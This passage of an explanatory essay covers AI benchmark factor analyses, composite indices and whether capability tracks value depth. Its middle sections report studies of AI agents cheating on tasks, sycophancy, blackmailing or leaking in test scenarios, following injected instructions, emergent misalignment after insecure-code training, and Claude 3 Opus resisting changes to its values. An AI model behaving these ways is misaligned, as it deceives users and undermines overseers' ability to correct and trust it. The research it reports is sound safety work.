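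Maimon and colleagues also compared their factors with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Two models with almost the same rating, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different strengths. However, a simple average of all the task scores correlated more strongly with the Arena ratings (0.86) than an average of the eight factors did (0.73). The factors gave more information about how models differed, but were less useful for predicting which model people preferred overall.

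### What is left after the first factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in the scores behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, less than in the other analyses, perhaps because the benchmarks included unusual tasks such as operating a computer and building factories in a video game.

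The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were better at working as agents, such as completing office tasks on a computer, than their overall level would suggest. They scored low if they were relatively better at understanding images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, which explains the joke in the title. A high score doesn't mean a model is better or worse overall, because the second component is independent of the first.

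The pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding and agents. It could also come partly from the method, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores by looking at similar models. If those models were often from the same company, this would make a company's models look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI uses the result to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce similar patterns of benchmark scores, just as one common ability and many small ones can produce the same correlations in people.

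Claude models were strong agents but not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that improving the two skills takes at least partly separate work. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. An unusual test that no developer had prepared for would give stronger evidence, and if scores on it still followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell which tests are new to a model.

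Krakauer sees signs of trade-offs between abilities in the scores that remain after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this is a consequence of the arithmetic. The first component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. What is left for each model then adds up to about zero, and if one remainder is positive, others have to be negative. With $k$ benchmarks whose remainders vary equally, the average correlation has to be

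$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

For five benchmarks, that is −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence that improving at one task makes a model worse at another. Competition mathematics still grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. But these groups describe the small part of the variance that the first component did not explain, among 19 models.

### How two tests of the same benchmarks disagreed

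Zhu tested in two ways whether the four economic benchmarks measure anything that a general index misses. The structural test examined how the scores group together. If the economic benchmarks measured something distinct, they should form their own factor after an adjustment for release date. Only one factor passed parallel analysis, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

The predictive test asked whether several numbers forecast a model's score better than one number does. It worked like this:

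1. Zhu set aside one economic benchmark.
2. The scores on the other eleven were reduced either to their average or to three factors.
3. A statistical model learned from some of the configurations how these numbers related to the missing benchmark.
4. It then predicted the missing scores of the remaining configurations.
5. Zhu repeated this for each economic benchmark and compared the errors.

The average alone accounted for about 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and the three factors accounted for about 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, so by this test a single number left out some useful information.

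Both results can be right because the tests used different standards. A second dimension counted as a factor only if it accounted for at least as much variance as about 1.6 average benchmarks, and it accounted for as much as 0.9. The extra factors passed the predictive test if they reduced the errors reliably, even if slightly. With 96 configurations, a real but minor second dimension could easily fail the structural test and pass the predictive one.

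The predictive result held for the simple linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed for methods based on decision trees. The three factors also helped to predict the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the missing information wasn't specific to economic tasks. And when Zhu set aside one economic benchmark, the other three remained in the data, so the test can't show what the economic benchmarks add as a group.

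### What one number can predict

A strong general factor makes an average of benchmark scores a good guide to performance on similar benchmarks. If all the benchmarks correlate at $r$, the average of $m$ of them correlates with the average of another $m$ at

$$\frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, models' average scores on six benchmarks would correlate at about 0.96 with their average scores on six others of the same kind. A model's average on one set therefore predicts its average on the other quite accurately.

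A single benchmark is harder to predict. When Zhu used the average of eleven benchmarks to forecast an economic one, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the usual spread between models. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent for different models, and one model's predicted score is $\Delta$ standard deviations above another's, the chance that it actually does better is

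$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{0.47\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. A model predicted to be a full standard deviation ahead would win about 93% of the time, but one predicted to be a tenth of a standard deviation ahead would win only about 56% of the time. A one-point lead on an index, such as Claude Opus 5.5's over GPT-6 Astra, is therefore a poor reason to expect the leader to do better on a particular new task.

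The general factor also doesn't determine how much each task should count. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, HumanEval, which tests programming, had a weight of 0.45 on the first component, about the same as the other four. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, which left only nine models with complete scores, HumanEval's weight fell to 0.20. A ranking based on the new weights would count programming less than half as much, although the programming problems were the same.

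An average score is least reliable for predicting performance on tasks unlike those it includes. If the image puzzles correlate with standard benchmarks at 0.09, a model one standard deviation above average on those benchmarks should be only about a tenth of a standard deviation above average on the puzzles. Ten models are too few to trust that exact figure, but it illustrates the risk of predicting performance on a new kind of task from a high average.

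## Does greater ability come with deeper values?

Benchmark scores may poorly predict whether a model stands by its values, because doing so is very unlike answering exam questions or writing code. Greater ability might still go with deeper values, just as skill at physics questions tends to go with skill at coding. Value depth has at least four parts that researchers can test.

| Part of value depth | What a test looks for | Evidence on AI models |
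|---|---|---|
| Consistency across situations | The same conduct in different kinds of task | Cheating tests, comparisons across languages |
| Stability under pressure | Conduct that survives a hard task, a pushy user or further training | Sycophancy tests, retraining experiments |
| Connection by reasons | Reasons that fit together and match what the model does | A study of stated preferences, single cases |
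| Extension to new cases | Sensible conduct in cases unlike the training examples | Very little |

A mind can have some of these qualities without the others. A bookkeeper who is scrupulous with clients' money but pads expense claims lacks consistency. If a colleague is honest about everything until a manager applies pressure, their honesty is consistent but not stable.

Deep values aren't necessarily good. A fanatic's cruel values can be consistent, stable and carefully reasoned. Moral standing doesn't depend on having deep values either, since a newborn baby matters a great deal but has no settled values.

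The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, divides moral competence in a similar way. Lazar first distinguishes knowing which actions the reasons support from being disposed to take them, since a person can be good at one and bad at the other. Judgements across many cases should also be consistent (the same answer to the same question), robust (the same answer after an irrelevant change) and coherent (answers to different questions that make sense together). Lazar thinks coherence matters most for new situations, because an incoherent agent's past judgements are a poor guide to what it will do next.

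### The orthogonality thesis and its rivals

In 2012, Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like axes at right angles. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would need to understand factories, markets and people, and so would a machine whose goal was to cure diseases. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a program too simple to represent a complicated goal.

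The opposing view is that moral judgement is partly a skill, and so improves with ability. Noticing that a joke will hurt someone takes perception, and working out whether a promise covers an unforeseen case takes reasoning. Lazar's experiments support this view as far as knowledge is concerned. Leading models did better than people, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of written cases. Irrelevant details hardly affected these models, but severely impaired the performance of a very small one.

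*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls several arguments dubious, including the bolder claim that smarter AI systems will also behave better. This claim relies on a correlation between intelligence and cooperative behaviour in people, and on the idea that cooperation helps with almost any goal. But an agent that cooperates only because it is useful will stop when cooperating is no longer useful, so this kind of cooperation fails the test of stability.

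Bostrom's thesis and the skill view conflict less than they seem to. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination can still be rare. A tall person can weigh less than a short one, but height and weight correlate. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think any fully rational agent would recognise moral reasons and act on them. Their view would refute the thesis only if skill at prediction and planning also made an agent fully rational in this sense.

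### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

Ren and colleagues measured which safety scores rise with capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variance, as a measure of capability. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

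$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is $1 - 24/120$, or 0.8. If the safety ranking were the exact reverse of the capability ranking, the correlation would be −1.

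A higher score means safer conduct on every test in the table, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms in everyday scenarios | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as awarding a scholarship | 0.33 |
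| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so the first three safety tests behaved much like ordinary capability tests. ETHICS tests knowledge of what is right, so a dishonest person could get full marks on it. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model does, and the more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and conduct but warn against assuming it holds for tests nobody has checked.

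With only 26 models, the true correlation for MACHIAVELLI could plausibly be between about −0.15 and −0.75. The models are also old, and Llama 3 70B was among the strongest. Their sycophancy may arise partly because a stronger model is better at working out what a user wants to hear.

That trend may not have lasted. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine newer AI agents for probability estimates, with and without a hint of what the user believed or stood to gain. They measured how far the hint moved each estimate, as a share of how far it could have moved. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 moved least, at 9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 moved 10% and DeepSeek V4 Pro moved 35%. Astra and Opus are also near the top of the Artificial Analysis index. The two experiments used different measures, but together they suggest that the link between capability and sycophancy isn't fixed.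 Developers may have trained newer models to be less sycophantic because the problem was well known.

### Do safety tests agree with each other?

If models differed in one general level of value depth, a model that behaved well on one test should usually behave well on others. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked this in an audit of tests for AI agents, which use tools and act in several steps. Three tests had scores for the same 18 models:

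- R-Judge shows a model records of what other agents did and asks whether the conduct was unsafe.
- InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in the data that a model's tools return, and records whether the model follows them.
- AgentHarm asks a model to carry out harmful tasks and measures how much of each task it completes.

The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. At that level, about 43% of pairs of models would change order from one test to the next, nearly the same share as for individual animals on two tasks. No factor passed parallel analysis, the check against chance. Wang and colleagues don't rule out a general safety factor, because 18 models are too few to settle the question. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off among the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the pattern disappeared when they tested all 18.

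The individual scores also need careful reading. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1, but it was one of the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by refusing or by being incompetent. On R-Judge, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of 21 models. The headline score is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, here 52.7%, and the share of unsafe cases caught, here 100%. That gives

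$$\frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.69$$

although the program has no ability to tell safe conduct from unsafe conduct.

Results from similar tests did agree. After an adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a test of whether models resist tricks meant to get harmful answers out of them. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence that models have a fairly consistent tendency in that area. It doesn't establish that the tendency extends to other areas, such as honesty about their own work.

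Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were better at finishing multi-step customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to avoid such misconduct less, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. The correlation was weaker in a larger group of 40, at −0.16, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include either value.

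The company behind a model seemed to matter more than its capability. Within single companies, the correlation between capability and avoiding misconduct averaged near zero, while models of similar capability from different companies behaved differently. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Some companies had only three or four models in the comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that conduct depends on training choices and not simply on ability.

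### Who cheats, and where

*CheatBench* tests consistency better because it gives the same agents a chance to cheat in ten kinds of work. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image's hidden data points to a file with the exact coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the pointer, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The table gives percentages for five of the ten categories.

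| Agent | Maths research | Drawing contest | Office work | Board games | Software repair | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 90 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 0 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

Even the best-behaved agent, Opus 5.5, was inconsistent. It never cheated in five categories but cheated in most of the maths runs, where it had to prove an open conjecture and could find a planted proof. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated less at maths than any other agent and never cheated at board games, but it cheated every time in the drawing contest. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index, yet Astra's average cheating rate was about four times as high.

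The agents' conduct also depended on things that shouldn't matter to an honest worker. Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 in two software programs for operating agents. Its average cheating rate, excluding sycophancy, was about 42% in its developer's own software and 97% in the general-purpose alternative. Adding "Don't cheat!" to a task could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it.

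In one run, Claude Opus 5 acted against reasons it had just stated. It had to design a protein for an assessment of its own ability, and a checking tool rejected its first seven designs. It then found a colleague's submission, wrote that using it would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, and opened the file in its next action. A single run can't establish how common this is, but a test that only asked the model whether it should copy a colleague's work would have recorded the right answer and missed this behavior.

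A cheating rate combines two quantities:

$$P(\text{cheats}) = P(\text{finds a way}) \times P(\text{cheats, having found it})$$

Suppose one agent finds every planted file and opens a fifth of them, while another finds a fifth of the files and opens them all. Both cheat in 20% of runs, but the second refrains only when it finds no file. A more capable agent finds more files, so it can cheat more often without any change in its values. Phan and colleagues compared newer agents with the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on matched tasks. The older agents found fewer clues and also cheated less often after finding one, so the newer agents' greater skill at searching doesn't explain the whole difference in cheating.

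More recent models have much lower rates on another test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from 25 scenarios, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

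Capability and good conduct partly go together in these models. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November, and both have low cheating rates, but Fable cheats about five times as often as Astra. The order of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash differs between the two cheating tests, with Grok having the slightly higher average on *CheatBench*.

Gray Swan's tracker includes a separate test of attacks that plant malicious instructions in a model's input. The low success rates that Fakti.bg reports from this test are 2.3% for attacks on Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, both Google models. Attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led Terminal-Bench 4.0, succeeded 64.7% of the time.

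Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. The difference between the two leaders therefore matters in practice. If an agent had 20 independent chances a day, a rate of 4.1% would mean cheating at least once on 57% of days, and a rate of 0.8% would mean cheating at least once on 15% of days.

These results are weaker evidence about how deep a model's values are. A model might rarely cheat because it is firmly committed to honest work, or because its developer trained it on many similar traps. Both kinds of model would behave the same in these 25 scenarios but could behave differently in a new one. A model might also behave well only when it suspects a test. Phan and colleagues found that agents which voiced this suspicion cheated no less often than others. That makes this explanation less likely for those agents,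 although a model could suspect a test without saying so.

### How narrow training can change broad conduct

Further training is a harsher test of stability. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or the place of AI in society.

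The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some answers praised AI enslaving humans or recommended dangerous acts. The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching code was just as unsafe, so the code alone can't have caused the change. The model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that would slip a security hole into a stranger's program. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

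A change in one narrow habit spread to many others, so a model's conduct in different areas must have something in common. There may therefore be a general factor of good conduct, which complicates the findings from the agent tests. But if 6,000 coding examples can shift that conduct, the values behind it are not very stable. The model's skill at coding did not prevent the shift.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a similar test of 13 models, in which larger models shifted more after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67. Models of around 4 to 8 billion parameters hardly changed, while DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, changed most. The true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the few models above 200 billion parameters account for most of it. One smaller model moved in the opposite direction.

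A plausible explanation is that larger models draw broader lessons from their examples. That ability would help a model extend good and bad values equally to new cases. Which values it extends would depend on its training.

Some of the apparent change may be a loss of skill. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models after training on 13 narrow datasets, and scores each on eight behaviours as well as overall. It warns that a model that has become worse at answering can get lower marks for conduct even if its disposition hasn't changed. Loss of skill can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-4B lost about as much capability as some of the most affected models but shifted only moderately.

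### The values that Claude models express

Cheating and harmful answers are failures, and they reveal little about what a model values when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) examined 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. They came in equal shares from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from 20 languages. An automated tool, itself running on Claude, marked which of 339 values each response expressed. Anthropic then looked for values that tended to appear together and summarised them as four axes:

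- deference to what the user wants, against caution about harm
- warmth, against rigour
- explaining at length, against brevity
- candour about uncertainty, against delivering a polished result

Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference, warmth and brevity, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution, rigour and longer explanations. These differences match what users had said about the models, but they are small. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6's average was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7's was 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If each model's conversations follow a bell curve around its average, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time.

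The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in expressed values. The first component of benchmark scores captures far more of the variation in those scores, but the comparison is unfair because a benchmark score averages many questions, while a single conversation is a noisy measure of values. Still, the four axes leave out much of the variation, so even a four-number profile is a rough summary of the values a model expresses.

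None of the axes measures how deep a model's values are. A warm reply, for example, can come from a settled concern for the user or from a habit of flattery. Anthropic's results are better evidence about consistency. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, Anthropic found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who asked about the same business plan in different languages could therefore get different impressions of it. Some of this variation may be appropriate, since conversational norms differ, but Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of it is desirable.

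Lazar and two colleagues tested whether models' stated preferences are consistent with one another. They took 100 statements, each with a feature that could be larger or smaller, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing. For example, the versions of a statement about saving lives might range from saving a few people to saving thousands. The models put the seven versions in the expected order about 97% of the time.

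In the harder part of the test, models chose between each version and an unrelated statement. A model that prefers saving more lives should choose to save them more often as their number grows, whatever the alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence on this part, while a model that had learned only to predict text scored 10%.

So even good models sometimes made choices that didn't fit an order they had endorsed. They were more coherent on subjects close to those their safety training covers than on others. This is some of the only evidence on the fourth part of value depth, and it suggests that models extend their values to unfamiliar cases less well than one would expect from their fluent moral reasoning. Lazar proposes that training strengthens one of the many characters a model can imitate, and that this character influences the model less in cases far from the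 training examples. Lazar has not yet tested this explanation.

### The dispute over Claude 3 Opus

Some users think Claude 3 Opus has the deepest values of any Claude model, although Anthropic released it in March 2024 and its successors are much better at coding. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who has spent a great deal of time with the model, discusses its character in *what makes Claude 3 Opus misaligned*. Despite the title, Janus considers it unusually close to having good values, and more committed to them than later models.

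According to Janus, Claude 3 Opus does poorly at coding work partly because it doesn't care much about coding. It prefers to act on lasting principles and pays too little attention to the problem in front of it. Janus compares it to a student who never learned to study for grades and spent the time on things that grades don't measure. Janus thinks newer models have learned to concentrate on the task at the expense of any larger purpose. Janus also thinks Claude 3 Opus has a broader intelligence than its coding suggests. The model's defenders report that it has learned to work with newer software tools and is good at directing other models.

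Janus counts the model's lack of curiosity as a real flaw, and thinks an ideal system would care about both the codebase and the larger purpose. One reader sums up the view as "ethical, but not industrious". Another guesses that training gave this model unusual room to form a coherent character from its separate impulses, while newer models are drilled in short-term habits. Janus would like Anthropic to find out what actually happened.

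The main weakness of this case is that its evidence consists largely of impressions from long conversations. People who like the model have most of those conversations and choose which ones to share. Janus claims to predict Claude 3 Opus better than anyone else, which would be easy to test. Someone could also collect several models' replies to new moral problems, remove the models' names, and ask both admirers and sceptics to judge which replies show the most consistent values.

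Sceptics also ask what Claude 3 Opus is committed to. One commenter cannot make sense of Janus's own preferences, and wonders how anyone could trust that the outcomes the model favours would be good for a randomly chosen person or animal. Even an admirer calls the model self-centred and says it tends to bend stories in its own favour, but also praises its stability and reports that it can always step out of a dark role, however deep the role-play has gone.

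However, stability also makes any mistakes in a model's values harder to correct. Research on Claude 3 Opus's conduct in training found that it sometimes acted to prevent changes to its values. This protects good values from careless or malicious developers, but nobody can yet check a model's values well enough to know whether they contain a mistake. A model that resists correction may therefore have deeper values than one that accepts it and still be more dangerous.

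If Janus is right, coding skill rose and value depth fell between Claude 3 Opus and its successors. Disproving this would not show that models that code better have deeper values. Settling the question would require a blind comparison, which nobody in this dispute has produced yet.

### Helping in parrots and primates

Some animals help others at no immediate gain to themselves. This is only a rough parallel to having values, because an animal can help out of habit or in response to begging, and researchers can't ask for its reasons. But if greater intelligence brought more concern for others, more intelligent species should at least tend to be more helpful.

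In 2020, Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern compared two clever kinds of parrot, African greys and blue-headed macaws. All the birds had learned to swap a metal token for a piece of nut. The experimenters then put two birds in neighbouring compartments. Only one bird had tokens, and only the other could reach the experimenter to trade them. The bird with tokens could pass them through a hole to its neighbour, which would get the food.

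Seven of the eight greys passed a token in their first trial, before any neighbour had passed one to them. They also passed more tokens when the neighbour could use them, so they weren't just playing with the hole. The six macaws passed hardly any, though they had learned the same exchange and so probably understood what tokens were for. The two species may differ because of their social lives, but comparing only two species can't identify the cause.

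In 2014, Judith Burkart and colleagues had made a broader comparison of 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children. An animal could pull a handle to bring food within reach of others in its group, but it couldn't pull and eat at the same time. The best predictor of how often a species helped was how much care its infants get from individuals other than their mothers, while brain size did not predict helping.

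Marmosets and tamarins, whose whole families carry and feed the young, helped far more than chimpanzees did, though a marmoset's brain weighs about 8 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Shared infant care fits these results better than intelligence does. Looking only at humans can't separate the two explanations, because humans have large brains and also share infant care.

That result is about differences between species, so it doesn't show whether cleverer individuals within a species are more helpful. It also relies on one way of measuring help. In other experiments, chimpanzees have handed people objects that were out of reach, so their low score here may partly reflect the food or the apparatus.

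## When is a single score useful, and what can be reported instead?

A single score leaves out a mind's values and most of its strengths and weaknesses, but it can still be useful to someone with a definite purpose. Suppose an office has 1,000 jobs a month for an AI model: 800 letters to draft and 200 spreadsheets to repair. Model A succeeds with 90% of letters and 60% of spreadsheets, and Model B with 80% and 95%. Neither model dominates the other, but the office can rank them by how many jobs each would get right:

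$$\text{A: } 800 \times 0.90 + 200 \times 0.60 = 840 \qquad \text{B: } 800 \times 0.80 + 200 \times 0.95 = 830$$

The weights come from the office's workload, so they aren't arbitrary. If a failed letter does about as much harm as a failed spreadsheet, Model A is the better choice for this office. An office with more spreadsheets might prefer Model B, and neither choice would show which model is more intelligent.

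A single score also ranks two systems reliably when one does at least as well as the other on every ability and better on at least one. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
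| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did better on seven abilities and equally well on the other three, so its total is higher whenever all the weights are positive. But the size of its lead depends on the weights. It would be 70 percentage points if only reasoning counted, and zero if only speed did. The totals are therefore good evidence that the models improved, but weaker evidence of how much.

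### The line from animals to AI

Some charts put animals, people and AI models on one rising line. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that no person's abilities are as uneven as an AI model's. It reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269, although it could write computer code and use dozens of languages.

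One commenter soon gave the same task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Another agreed that AI abilities are uneven, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. The commenter thought a single line would then describe the broad trend reasonably well. The post's author still thought a single line was the wrong way to describe the trend.

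The commenter is right about the start and end of the timeline, when either people or AI are better at every task. In between, the date when AI overtakes people overall depends on how the tasks are weighted. If AI overtook people at the first task in 2022 and at the last in 2027, every set of weights would put that date between 2022 and 2027.

The word "almost" is a difficulty because computers overtook people at arithmetic decades ago, and people may stay ahead at some task for a long time. The crossing is short only if everyone agrees to give such exceptions little weight. While it lasts, the line is also a poor guide to what any particular model can do.

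### Conditions for a sound index

A single score is easier to defend if its makers say what it is for. For example, an office can check whether a score predicts how many of its monthly jobs a model gets right. It's much less clear how anyone would check a score meant to measure intelligence in general.

The makers should also publish the weights and the separate scores, so that readers with other purposes can recalculate the total. They should then test whether the order survives reasonable changes to the weights. If letters make up a share $s$ of the office's work, then

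$$\text{A's lead} = \left[0.90s + 0.60(1-s)\right] - \left[0.80s + 0.95(1-s)\right] = 0.45s - 0.35$$

Model A leads only if letters are more than about 78% of the work. If their share varies between 70% and 90%, the ranking changes, so the office might as well treat the models as tied and buy the cheaper one. Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index would also fail this kind of check. A fuller check would leave out each test in turn and try other ways of averaging.

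Tracking progress also requires the tests to stay the same. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that the fourth version of the same index replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered. GPT-5.2 then led with 51 points, a score that is not directly comparable with scores on other versions.

### Ten abilities and one average

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. For instance, an AI model may have to list uses for a pencil, recall the gist of a story or work out which flat pattern folds into a cube. Both models scored zero for storing new memories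 because neither could keep learning from its experience.

Averaging the ten scores brings back the weighting problem. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted each ability at 10% to reward breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. For example, a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend also reporting the ten separate scores. Their project page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both far behind the best models of late 2026.

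Even with equal weights, there are several ways to take an average. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness point for point, while others penalise unevenness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages:

$$A_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, and a lower $p$ gives low scores more influence. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. Suppose one system scores 100 and 25 on two abilities, and another scores 55 on both. The first has a higher ordinary average (62.5 versus 55) but a lower geometric mean (50 versus 55).

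Fourati averaged the results for $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score fell from 58% (the figure in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4's fell from 27% to 7%. The models stayed in the same order, as they must when one dominates the other, but GPT-5's score was now more than three times GPT-4's, up from about twice.

The new scores depend on another arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with a hundredth of full marts would give the same model about 39%.

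Fourati argues that the lower scores are more realistic, partly because 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard the questions are. But the concern behind the method is reasonable, since skill at mathematics doesn't help much with a job that requires remembering what happened last week.

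### Separating ability from evenness

To tell apart systems that have the same average but fail at different levels of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use two numbers, both based on a scale of task difficulty. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. Its capability $\Psi$ and its spread $S$ are

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

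Generality is $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread. A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has zero spread, so its generality is infinite even if its capability is low.

Take a set of tasks with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 4. At each level, half use words and half use pictures. System A solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none above it. System B solves every word task and no picture task. Both solve 50% of the tasks and have a capability of 2, but their spreads differ:

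$$S_A = \sqrt{2 \times 2 - 2^2} = 0 \qquad S_B = \sqrt{2 \times 4 - 2^2} = 2$$

System A is therefore more general. Researchers can use the calculation to identify B as a specialist without first sorting the tasks into words and pictures. This is useful because they often don't know in advance where an animal or a model will be weak.

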